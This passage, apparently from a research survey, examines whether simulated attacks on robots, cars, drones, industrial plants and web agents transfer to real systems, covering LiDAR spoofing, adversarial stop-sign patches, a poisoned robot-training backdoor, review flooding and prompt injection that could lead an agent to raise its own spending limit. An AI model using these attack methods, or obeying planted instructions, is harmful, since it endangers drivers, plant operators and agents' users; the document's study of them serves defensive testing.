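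The defence compares the speed and direction estimated from LiDAR with those from the inertial sensors, and switches to the inertial sensors if the two differ too much. In simulation, about 4% of its detections were false alarms, and it missed about 3% of what it should have detected. But Nagata and colleagues had tuned the attack to confuse the matching software rather than to stay below the detector's threshold. They cite an estimate that an error of only 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. A tester should therefore also try a slower attack that aims for a small error without setting off the alarm.

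### Simulators that learn from video

An engineer can test the equation for the tank against the real tank. With the outlet closed, ten minutes of pumping should raise the level by 1.2 metres. If the level rises by only 1.1 metres, the simulator may have the wrong cross-section, or the tank may leak. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, point out that a simulator based on equations can still fail if it omits an important quantity or uses equations that do not suit the situation. The engineer can at least inspect the equations for the mistake.

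Inspection is harder with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts future observations from past ones. A developer could use one as a simulator by giving it camera images and the robot's actions, then having it generate the next images. Its training does not guarantee that those images obey physical law.

Thorpe and colleagues tested several kinds of model on scenes that looked almost the same but had different physics. In one, a ball rolled into a tower of blocks made of either wood or steel. In another, a robot pushed a wall near the top or bottom, which determined whether the wall tipped over or slid. In a third, a robot poured liquids as thin as water or as thick as honey. The models often produced convincing explanations, videos or plans with the wrong outcome.

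According to the paper, this happens because the same images are compatible with different physical systems. A video of a closed box does not reveal its mass, so a model given only video of the box standing still cannot reliably predict how far it will slide when a robot hits it. More videos of the same kind make the predictions look better but still don't reveal the mass. The paper argues for a different design, and its scenes were chosen to expose this weakness. It acknowledges that a model may learn the right physics if its training includes suitable experiments, and that learned simulators can be accurate within a limited range of conditions.

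The state-adversarial model keeps the true state s separate from the false observation ν(s), but a video model may have no representation of the state apart from the images or some internal code for them. Suppose a tester edits a frame so that a shelf appears farther away, then has the model generate the next frame from the edited one. The model may treat the shelf as having actually moved, and the robot then drives without a collision through space that the real shelf would occupy. To avoid this, the tester needs a separate record of where everything is, and must edit only the copy of the image that the robot receives.

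Sensor checks may also stop working in such a simulator. If the water in a generated video slowly gains volume, a mass-balance check will raise an alarm even without an attacker. An engineer who relaxes the check to stop the false alarms may miss real attacks.

### Why text has no natural boundary

A browser agent has no equivalent of the LiDAR measurements. Anyone who can write in a text box can enter any text that fits, and they can make that text more effective without the better laser that a stronger LiDAR attack would need.

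Testers also lack a useful measure of how large a change is. Inserting "not" into "The customer has approved this refund" reverses what the agent should do. Changing one digit of an account number sends the money to someone else, but rewriting the entire page in different words might have no effect. If B(s) permits only changes of a few characters, it includes some of the most harmful edits and excludes long instructions that real attackers use. A tester could try to measure the change in meaning instead, but the measuring program would have to interpret the attacker's text, which might fool it.

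A small change to an input can have a large effect on a neural network, whether the input is text or a camera image. With a camera, the tester can measure which changes a lamp, a laser or a sticker can produce. But a 100-character message made of letters and spaces can take about 10¹⁴³ forms, and an attacker can type any of them equally easily.

Majority voting also works poorly when an attacker can add sensors. The results of Fawzi and colleagues assume that the number of sensors is fixed and that the attacker controls fewer than half of them. Suppose a shopping agent treats each product review as a sensor, and 40 honest customers report that a kettle leaks. An attacker who posts 41 favourable reviews from new accounts has the majority. Adding a false sensor to a water plant requires access to the plant, whereas an online account may cost almost nothing. No conservation law links the reviews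 to the kettle's actual condition, so the false reviews can agree perfectly with each other.

For these reasons, B(s) has no natural boundary when the observation is text. Even Secure-CUA's division of a page into trusted and untrusted parts depends on the website's permissions. If the shop starts letting customers edit product titles, B(s) will grow even if attackers become no more skilled.

### Replacing physical limits with rules

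Software has advantages that partly make up for the lack of physical limits. Developers can copy a digital system exactly, log every change and often undo it. They can also write rules that serve some of the same purposes as physical constraints.

For software agents, accounting rules can partly substitute for conservation of mass. Money that leaves one account must appear in another, so a page that reports a payment should match an entry in the bank's ledger. An agent that checks the ledger through a separate connection has something like a second sensor. This check helps with payments, stock levels and bookings, which leave records, but not with claims such as that a kettle leaks.

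A digital signature, which the sender computes from the message and a secret key, lets the recipient check who sent the message and detect any later change. If a level sensor signs its readings, an attacker on the plant's network who lacks the key cannot alter them undetected. But the signature does not show that a reading is true. A LiDAR would sign a point cloud containing false points, because the attacker's laser acts before the signing. A shop's secure connection likewise delivers a malicious review exactly as the attacker wrote it. Signatures and physical cross-checks therefore protect against different attacks, and a plant may need both.

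Rules about actions can be more powerful, because they can limit the damage even when B(s) has no limit. Let A(s) be the set of actions that software outside the agent permits in the true state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return of action a, including the effects of later attacks. If the agent can take only permitted actions, then for every false observation ŝ,

Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s, a) ≥ min over a in A(s) of Q(s, a)

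The left side is an average over permitted actions, so it cannot be lower than the return of the worst action. The false observation does not appear on the right side, so the tester can calculate a worst case without knowing what the attacker will write.

A bank might refuse to let an agent spend more than $200 a day. No web page could then make the agent spend more than $1,400 in a week. An overflow pipe similarly limits the water level in a tank, because it drains the excess even if the controller's reading shows the tank as empty.

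The calculation is only as reliable as the rule it is based on. If the bank limits each payment to $200 but sets no daily total, 50 payments would total $10,000. If the agent can change the account's settings, an attacker might plant an instruction that gets it to raise the limit first. The rule also covers only the harm its author had in mind, so a spending limit would not stop the agent from emailing the user's bank statements to a stranger.

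Critics of this approach can also point out that people make mistakes when they configure rules. An administrator can accidentally disable a permission check, which can't happen with a physical law such as the conservation of mass. Singh and colleagues note that software containers, a common way of isolating programs, depend on the configuration of the computer that runs them and on the origin of the software inside.

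Physical protection has similar weaknesses. An overflow pipe can be blocked, a power company can leave a substation unlocked, and a LiDAR's random timing helps only if its designers made it hard to predict. In practice, the choice is often between two systems that both rely on people. Physical law still has an advantage because some limits hold even after those people make a mistake.

### Evidence that would help decide

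Researchers who test only rules they wrote themselves cannot settle how far imposed limits can replace physical ones, because ordinary administrators may write worse rules. Auditors could take a random sample of agents in real companies, ask each owner what the agent must never be able to do, and try to make the agent do it in a contained copy of the system. If they examined 300 independent systems and found no way past the rules in any of them, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such systems had a weakness they could find. If they got past the rules in 15, that would suggest that about one system in 20 had rules its owner should not treat as hard constraints.

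The auditors should test against adaptive attackers who target the rules and their configuration, as well as attackers who write persuasive text. The LiDAR limits weakened as attackers built better equipment, whereas permissions may weaken because employees connect new tools or grant exceptions. Only repeated audits could measure how quickly that happens, so the auditors should return after several months.

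Investigators could use records of real incidents to separate cases in which an attacker got past a rule from those in which every action was permitted but the result was still harmful. If attackers got past a rule in most cases, better enforcement could make rules more like physical constraints. If most cases involved only permitted actions, developers would have to forbid more actions and measure how many legitimate tasks the agent could then no longer complete.

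## Do simulated results hold for real robots, vehicles and plants?

Even if a simulator models the speed of light correctly, the simulated robot may respond to a false pallet differently from the real robot. To find out, a team has to run the same trials in simulation and on the real robot and compare the results.

### Comparing a simulator with a robot

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ran the same policies in a simulator and on real robot arms, in about 1,500 trials. The tasks were picking up cans, moving objects and opening drawers. Their simulator, SIMPLER, copies two robot setups that many researchers use. They wanted it to predict correctly which of two policies works better on the real arms, and did not expect the simulated success rates to equal the real ones.

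They used two measures. Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 when the simulated success rates rise in a straight line with the real ones, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) counts ranking mistakes, and gives a mistake more weight when the two policies differ more on the real robot. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the real success rates of policies i and j,

RankViolation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator reverses their order, and 0 otherwise

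MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ RankViolation(i, j)

where N is the number of policies. Neither measure checks whether the success rates themselves are right. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which presents a simulator for a surgical robot, adds the mean bias error, the average of the simulated rate minus the real rate. The following invented example applies all three measures to three policies and three simulators.

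| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | r | MMRV | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80% | 50% | 40% | | | |
| Simulator 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 | 0 | −30 points |
| Simulator 2 | 60% | 20% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.067 | −20 points |
| Simulator 3 | 50% | 60% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.200 | −17 points |

Simulator 2 reverses B and C, which differ by 10 points on the real robot. The worst violation is 0.1 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for A, so the MMRV is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. Simulator 3 also makes one ranking mistake, but it reverses A and B, which differ by 30 points. It has the smallest mean bias because its errors partly cancel, yet a team relying on it would deploy the wrong policy. A team using Simulator 1 would always choose the right policy, but the simulator would be useless for showing that a failure rate is below a safety limit.

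For six policies on one of the two real setups, SIMPLER's average r was 0.92 and its average MMRV was 0.056. To achieve this, Li and colleagues adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it moved like the real one, put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects, and matched the objects' colours and textures to those of the real objects.

Making only part of the scene realistic could make the simulator worse. On the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching, 0.050 with full matching, and 0.142 when the background and drawer matched the real ones but the robot did not. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues that teams should judge a simulator by paired measurements, not by how real it looks.

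Researchers can also check whether a change in conditions has the same effect in simulation and in reality. Li and colleagues changed the lighting, the background, the tabletop, the camera position and the clutter on the table. Unfamiliar patterned tabletops reduced success by 25% on average in reality and 24% in simulation, while plain ones reduced it by 4% and 2%. In simulation, one policy, Octo-Base, also appeared unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. They covered the real arm in gift wrap and found the same sensitivity.

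### Later paired results

Simulators built since then vary widely in how well they match real robots. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a robot's workspace in simulation, ranked three policies perfectly on two tasks (r = 0.98 and 0.99), but its simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that a learned video model accurately ranked eight versions of a robot policy on ordinary tasks, even though such models aren't guaranteed to obey physical laws.

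Other comparisons were less favourable. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models on a simulated and a real robot benchmark. The rank correlations between the two were only 0.18 to 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement was worst on tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes.

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) found that in eight of nine comparisons between two policies, the one that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot. In the ninth, the policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time on the real robot but 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation. This error adds little to the MMRV because the real success rates differed by only five points, even though the second policy's success rate in simulation was more than double its real one.

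Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RobotAgentBench*, extended the comparison to household robots that have to work out what to do as well as do it. They reconstructed a real home in simulation and tested three systems on matched tasks in the real and simulated homes, with 30 instances of each task in each. In one system, GPT-6 Astra controls the robot by writing and running programs through the coding agent Codex. The other two, InternVLA-A1.5 and OpenWAM-Alpha, are neural networks that control the robot directly. The scores below are out of 100 and give partial credit for progress. The average covers five abilities, including robustness to disturbances such as a person moving an object or a change in lighting.

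| System | Average, simulated | Average, real | Robustness, simulated | Robustness, real | Open-ended chores, simulated | Open-ended chores, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 34.2 | 31.9 | 26.8 | 24.0 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 42.7 | 30.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The simulator ranked the three systems correctly on average score and on robustness. It put the two neural networks in the wrong order on open-ended chores, such as preparing dinner, but both scored close to zero there. The largest error was in InternVLA-A1.5's robustness score, which was 12.7 points lower in reality. Its lead over Codex in robustness shrank from about 16 points to 6. A team choosing between them would still have chosen correctly but would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

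In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user leaves out details that a person would not need. For example, they shortened "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" to "put the earphones on the table". In simulation, the shorter instructions cut one model's success rate by 15.1 points, from 43.5% to 28.4%. On a real robot arm, success fell by 31.9 points, from 77.8% to 45.9%, in 270 trials (54 instructions, five times each).

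Qu and colleagues conclude that the real world amplifies the problem. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because the real tasks were simpler and started from a much higher success rate. Relative to the starting rate, success fell by 35% in simulation and 41% in reality. Qu and colleagues suggest camera noise and imprecise movement as causes, but showing how much of the remaining difference they explain would require matched tasks.

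RobotAgentBench tests ordinary variation and disturbances, and VagueBench tests missing context. Neither benchmark includes an adversary who chooses the lighting or the wording to make the robot fail.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A team that knows its simulator is biased can measure the bias and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. The team draws a large random sample of scenes, runs all of them in simulation and runs a random subset on the real robot as well. The estimate of real performance is

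average simulated score over all scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired scenes

Suppose the simulator gives an average score of 70% over 1,000 scenes. In the 60 scenes that the team also ran on the robot, the simulator averaged 68% and the robot 55%. The simulator's average was 13 points too high in those scenes, so SureSim subtracts 13 points from 70% and estimates the robot's average score at 57%. It also calculates a confidence interval, which remains valid however inaccurate the simulator is.

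But a bad simulator makes the interval wide. Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For an equally narrow interval, SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone when the correlation between paired real and simulated scores was 0.72, and over 20% fewer when it was 0.59. In a third experiment, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

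Running more simulations helps only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the paired trials. Badithela and colleagues reused objects to run as many as 50,000 simulated trials, but SureSim's interval did not shrink further beyond about 5,000 trials.

The method could also be used for attacks if the team drew them at random from a fixed list and ran some of them on the real robot. It would then estimate the average real-world success rate of attacks on that list, but not how well the best attack would do.

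### Fooling a detector and fooling a car

Many experiments on attacks test only one component, such as the neural network that detects road signs. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined whether attacks that fool the detector also make the car run a stop sign. The study tested three published attacks, which use a printed pattern on a stop sign to hide it from the detector, against four detectors.

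Researchers first filmed printed signs on a real road and measured how often each detector missed them at different distances. They then put those miss rates into a driving simulator that also contained the rest of the car's software, including a tracker, which remembers objects between camera frames, and the programs that plan and control the car's movements. They drove the simulated car ten times at each speed.

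The most successful attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances. None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. They worked best when the sign was far away, where the detectors often missed even an unaltered sign. As the car came closer, the detector found the sign again before the car had to brake.

The tracker strengthens this defence. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres one of the attacked detectors still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames. If a tracker discards a sign only after six consecutive misses, and misses are independent, the chance that any six given frames are all misses is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million. Real misses may come in runs, for example when glare lasts for several frames. The simulator dropped detections at random within each distance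 range, so it could have understated the attacks' effect by leaving out such runs.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking.

| Attack and detector | Sign hidden, original | Car runs sign, original | Sign hidden, redesigned | Car runs sign, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
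| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% figure required a further change to the attack. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign less often overall than the original attack on YOLO v2, yet it made the car run the sign every time at 35 miles per hour. The attack with the higher component success rate, averaged over all distances, is therefore not always the more dangerous one.

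Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks meant to hide traffic signs from four real cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from popular brands. Because the cars' own software is secret, they designed each attack against a publicly available detector as a stand-in. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign. They tried 30 combinations of attack, stand-in detector, car and sign, three times each.

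The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors the attacks weren't designed for.

The earlier success rates were too high for one attack and too low for the other. FTE had succeeded 89.8% of the time against other researchers' detectors but never worked on the cars. RP₂ had succeeded 18.9% of the time, but one version of it hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. A manufacturer that used the earlier rates to decide which attack to test first would have started with FTE instead of RP₂.

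The overall rate was probably low partly because three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory helps an attacker who wants to show the car a fake sign, because one detection is enough. An attack with a 10% chance of working at each moment would succeed 65% of the time over the same ten moments (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

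Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also withstood every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The experiment covered only sunny afternoons and a speed of five miles per hour, and an attacker who could study the cars' own detectors might do much better.

### Attacks on real robots and drones

Attacks on robot arms have worked more consistently. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes placing a printed pattern in front of a real arm controlled by the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-7B. In 50 trials per condition, the pattern cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that patterned cubes and cylinders designed in a simulator also misled a real robot. They were slightly less effective than in simulation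 because of lighting, shadows and print quality.

A robot arm lacks the memory of road signs that can protect a vehicle, and its neural network often turns each new image almost directly into a movement. Its mechanics can still weaken an attack. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) points out that a real robot smooths its path between commands, so a brief wrong command may have little effect. The same attack would look stronger in a simulation where the arm carries out every command exactly.

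*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a backdoor on a real robot arm by adding two poisoned demonstrations to every 200 clean ones in the arm's training data. The backdoor was meant to make the arm ignore its instructions and put an extra blue cup on a plate whenever that cup was in view. In 80 trials with the extra cup, the arm put it on the plate in 46 and failed at its assigned task in 72. The 72 failures overstate the attack's effect, because the arm also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup. The 46 placements are better evidence, since the arm is unlikely to put the wrong cup on the plate by accident.

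Two studies tested attacks on drones that use a camera to follow a person or vehicle. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the motorised mount that keeps the camera steady, so that the drone would lose its target and follow another. The physical results broadly matched the simulated ones, and the attack made a commercial drone in flight switch targets 60% of the time. The failures seem to have come from imprecise control of the sound rather than from the drone's software resisting the attack, so an attacker with better equipment might succeed more often.

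*FlyTrap* (2025) tested an attack that makes a drone fly towards the attacker. The best pattern fooled only 18.2% of the tracking models it was not designed for, but the attack fooled all three consumer drones. As with RP₂, a low success rate on researchers' models was poor evidence that a commercial product was safe.

### How a simulator can err in either direction

These cases suggest that a simulator overstates an attack when it leaves out something that would reduce the attack's effect, such as a tracker, a memory for signs or a mechanical delay, and understates an attack when it leaves out the physical process that the attack exploits. If a simulated drone's camera mount doesn't respond to sound, a search in that simulator can't find the Banshee attack. A LiDAR model that returns distances without simulating individual pulses has no firing times for an attacker to predict.

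A simulation of the water plant could overstate the harm from one attack and understate the harm from another. If an attacker makes the level reading too low, the simulated tank overflows, but the real tank may have a float switch that cuts the pump's power before that happens. If the attacker instead makes the reading jump above and below the pump's threshold every few seconds, the simulated water level barely moves and the test records no harm. But the real pump motor may overheat from the constant restarts.

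A hardware-in-the-loop test would catch some of these errors. If the engineers connected the real controller to a simulated tank, they would see how quickly it responds to changing readings and whether it limits the number of restarts. They would still need the real motor, or measurements from it, to learn when it overheats.

### Why agreement on clean tasks is not enough

Most of the paired trials with good agreement used clean observations, and developers often tune their simulators to match such observations. Li and colleagues adjusted their simulated arm to follow recorded movements of the real one. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until their policy performed as well as possible. Both adjustments are sensible for predicting ordinary performance, but neither gives a reason to expect the simulated camera to respond correctly to a lamp shining into it.

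Suppose the warehouse team has two control programs, and both settings agree closely when nobody attacks.

| | Clean, simulated | Clean, real | Lamp, simulated | Lamp, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 88% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Program B | 79% | 80% | 50% | 60% |

On clean runs, the simulated success rates are within two points of the real ones, and the simulator ranks the programs correctly. Under attack, A does better than B in simulation but succeeds half as often as B on the real robot. This could happen if a real lamp leaves holes in the depth image that A cannot handle and the simulator omits. The team could not detect this problem from the clean results.

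The team would need an experiment with all four columns:

1. Choose several control programs and about 100 starting positions, and draw the lamp's angle, brightness and timing at random for each position.
2. Run every program from every position in simulation and on the real robot, with and without the lamp, and vary the order of the real runs at random. Use low speeds and soft shelves.
3. Record the errors in the depth image as well as whether the robot completes its task, so that the team can tell whether a mismatch comes from the camera model or from the rest of the robot.
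4. For each program, subtract the success rate with the lamp from the rate without it, and compare this drop in the two settings.
5. Search for the most damaging lamp settings in simulation and try them on the robot. Then search on the robot and replay the results in simulation.

In the table, the lamp lowers program A's result by 18 points in simulation and 60 in reality, so the simulator understates the attack's effect by 42 points. It overstates the effect on program B, where the drop is 29 points in simulation and 20 in reality. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of attacks on robot arms, reports a similar comparison as a transfer rate, the percentage of the simulated effect that remains on the real robot. For program B, the transfer rate would be 20/29, or 69%.

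With 100 real runs in each condition, the margin of error on the real drop is at most about 14 points, and matching the starting positions would usually reduce it. This margin is small enough to detect the error for program A but not the nine-point error for program B. The second half of step 5 is the slowest part, because the robot can try only a few attacks an hour. It is still worth doing, because a search that starts in the simulator can't find attacks that the simulator cannot represent. Good agreement between the simulated and real results would give the team reason to raise the transfer grade in its weakest-link assessment, at least for attacks with a lamp.

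Vehicle regulators already require evidence of this general kind. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track or a road. The manufacturer must show that the tool is valid for the scenario concerned and compare its results with physical tests. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, asks for an assessment of five properties of the simulation:

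- capability, or what the simulation can do and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, which includes the training its users need and how well the manufacturer manages its use
- fitness for purpose, or how well it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

A manufacturer that submitted simulated attacks as evidence would seem to need physical tests of those attacks, because the simulation tool must be valid for the scenario being tested. A close match between simulated and real ordinary drives would not show that the simulated camera responds correctly to a stop sign with an attack pattern on it.

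## Do simulated results hold for real software and web agents?

A sandbox for a browser agent doesn't need to model cameras or brakes, but it can still leave out things that matter. The simulated shop may never time out, and the simulated customer may always have the order number ready. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that researchers should describe such differences in the terms that roboticists already use. They define the gap for a policy π as

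G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ and ψᵣ are the same score, measured in simulation and in the real environment. If the score is an attack success rate, a positive gap means that the sandbox overstates the danger. They trace the gap to four parts of the Markov decision process:

- Observations differ if real users make typing errors or write in a language that the tests left out.
- Actions differ if the real agent has to choose among many tools with similar names.
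- Transitions differ if a real service times out or returns half an answer.
- Rewards differ if the test counts only completed tasks, while the agent's owner also pays for delays and fees.

### Small differences that change the ranking

Their main example concerns observations and comes from an earlier study of tool calls in several languages. An agent that receives a request in Chinese often picks the right tool but enters a Chinese value where the software accepts only English. The table shows how often each model's tool calls contained errors.

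| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% |

GPT-5 came fourth of the five models in English and first in Chinese. A company that tested only in English would have chosen Granite, which made far more errors than GPT-5 in Chinese.

Changes in how the environment responds can also change how agents rank. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that type commands into a terminal. They took tasks that an agent had solved and removed a condition the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. The goal stayed the same, and the task was still solvable.

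On one set of 140 tasks, changing the tasks cut GPT-5.5's success rate from 97.0% to 74.5%. GPT-5.4-mini led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 percentage points on the original tasks but trailed it by 12 on the changed ones. The researchers kept only changes that broke the original solution, so these drops measure how well agents recover when an assumption fails, not how often assumptions fail in ordinary use.

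Different scoring rules can make an agent's results differ between simulation and a live product even if it behaves identically in both. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, scored its attacks with both a language model judge and a simple programmed check. The judge counted 19.6% of the attacks as successful, while the check counted 15.4%. A team that used the judge in its sandbox and the check on its live product would find a gap of about four percentage points caused only by the scoring.

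A bad rule for scoring ordinary tasks can also make the results of a security test misleading. Caban cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. An agent that does nothing also resists every injection, so a test built on those tasks could make it look both useful and secure.

### Simulated users

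Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer. The best-known is τ-bench, in which the agent handles retail orders and airline bookings. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This 9-point difference is as large as many differences between agents.

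They then replaced the simulated customer with people on 18 of the tasks, choosing three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five, so the simulated success rate on this set was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

The overall difference is small partly because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Selection probably explains part of the difference on the hardest tasks, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five simulated runs about a third of the time.

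Simulated customers also represented some people better than others. Across the difficulty levels, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%).

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulated customers on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models used as customers made the agent look better than it was.

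These models were easier customers than real people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulated customers also tended to supply names and order numbers straight away and seldom complained when something went wrong. In a small trial on 50 tasks, when a model was told to behave more like the people in the study, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, although some of its habits became more realistic.

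People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. People's judgments can also be wrong, since a customer may leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong order.

Neither study included an attacker, so they do not show whether simulated customers make attacks look more or less successful. A vague request might make an agent look for instructions on the page, where an attacker could have planted some. But an impatient customer might notice an unwanted order and stop it. Tests such as AgentDojo's largely avoid this problem because the user gives only one fixed instruction, at the start.

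### Language models that simulate software

A language model that simulates banking or calendar software must write the reply that the agent sees and keep track of the software's data. *EnvSimBench* measured these two abilities separately, using 400 tool calls from 167 simulated environments. Each model received the stored data, the tool call and the tool's code, then predicted the tool's reply and every change to the data. A program ran the real code and checked both predictions.

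All seven models left the stored data correct at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but they did much worse on the 300 calls that changed something.

| Model | Reply correct | Stored data correct |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3% | 23.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 21.3% | 22.7% |
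| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 17.3% |

MiniMax and Claude often left out the structure that should surround the reply, which lowered their scores in the first column. The other five models, by contrast, produced replies that were much more accurate than their records. When a call should have changed at least three items and the model got the stored data wrong, four of these five models still replied correctly in 50% to 64% of cases. In those cases, the agent would have no sign of the error.

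Some errors went beyond missing details. Given a call to analyze one stock, Toyota, DeepSeek also added a complete analysis of Sony to the stored data. In another case, several models rejected valid wildlife sightings as duplicates or for supposedly invalid latitudes, although the code had no rule that would reject them.

The scores probably understate how useful these simulators are. A prediction counted as wrong if any item differed, and some items recorded when the program ran, which no model could have known. In many tests, a wrong timestamp would not matter. But errors accumulate over a run. On a larger set of calls, the best model was right 81% of the time when a call changed only one item. If errors are independent, five such calls in a row would leave the data correct only about 35% of the time. When a call changed five items, no model was right more than 6% of the time. Letting the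 models reason before answering raised accuracy on state-changing calls only slightly, to between 19% and 25%.

Such an error could reverse the result of a security test. Suppose an agent pays an attacker because of a planted invoice, and the simulated bank confirms the payment but does not subtract the money from the account. A check of the final balance would then record the attack as a failure.

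Testers can avoid this by implementing the tools in code or by scoring what the agent tried to do. Dziemian and colleagues used the second method in most of their contest's scenarios. The tools' replies came from a language model or prewritten text, and a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call.

### Simulated attackers

Some developers train agents to defend computer networks. The agent receives information about the network and can scan a computer, disconnect it or restore it from a clean copy. Developers train it in simulation because it learns partly from its mistakes, which would be damaging on a real network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists and divides the sim-to-real gap for these agents into two parts.

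The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including how ordinary users and attackers behave. The modelling gap arises when developers turn a network into something an agent can learn from, because they must choose what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how much time passes between steps and what earns a reward. An observation might contain only one bit per computer, recording whether security software has detected a break-in. The agent might lose two points for every compromised computer and one for restoring a computer, and gain a tenth of a point for taking no action.

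Even a perfect copy of the network would be of limited use to an agent that receives only one bit of information about each computer. More detailed observations would not help much either if the simulated attacker always behaved the same way.

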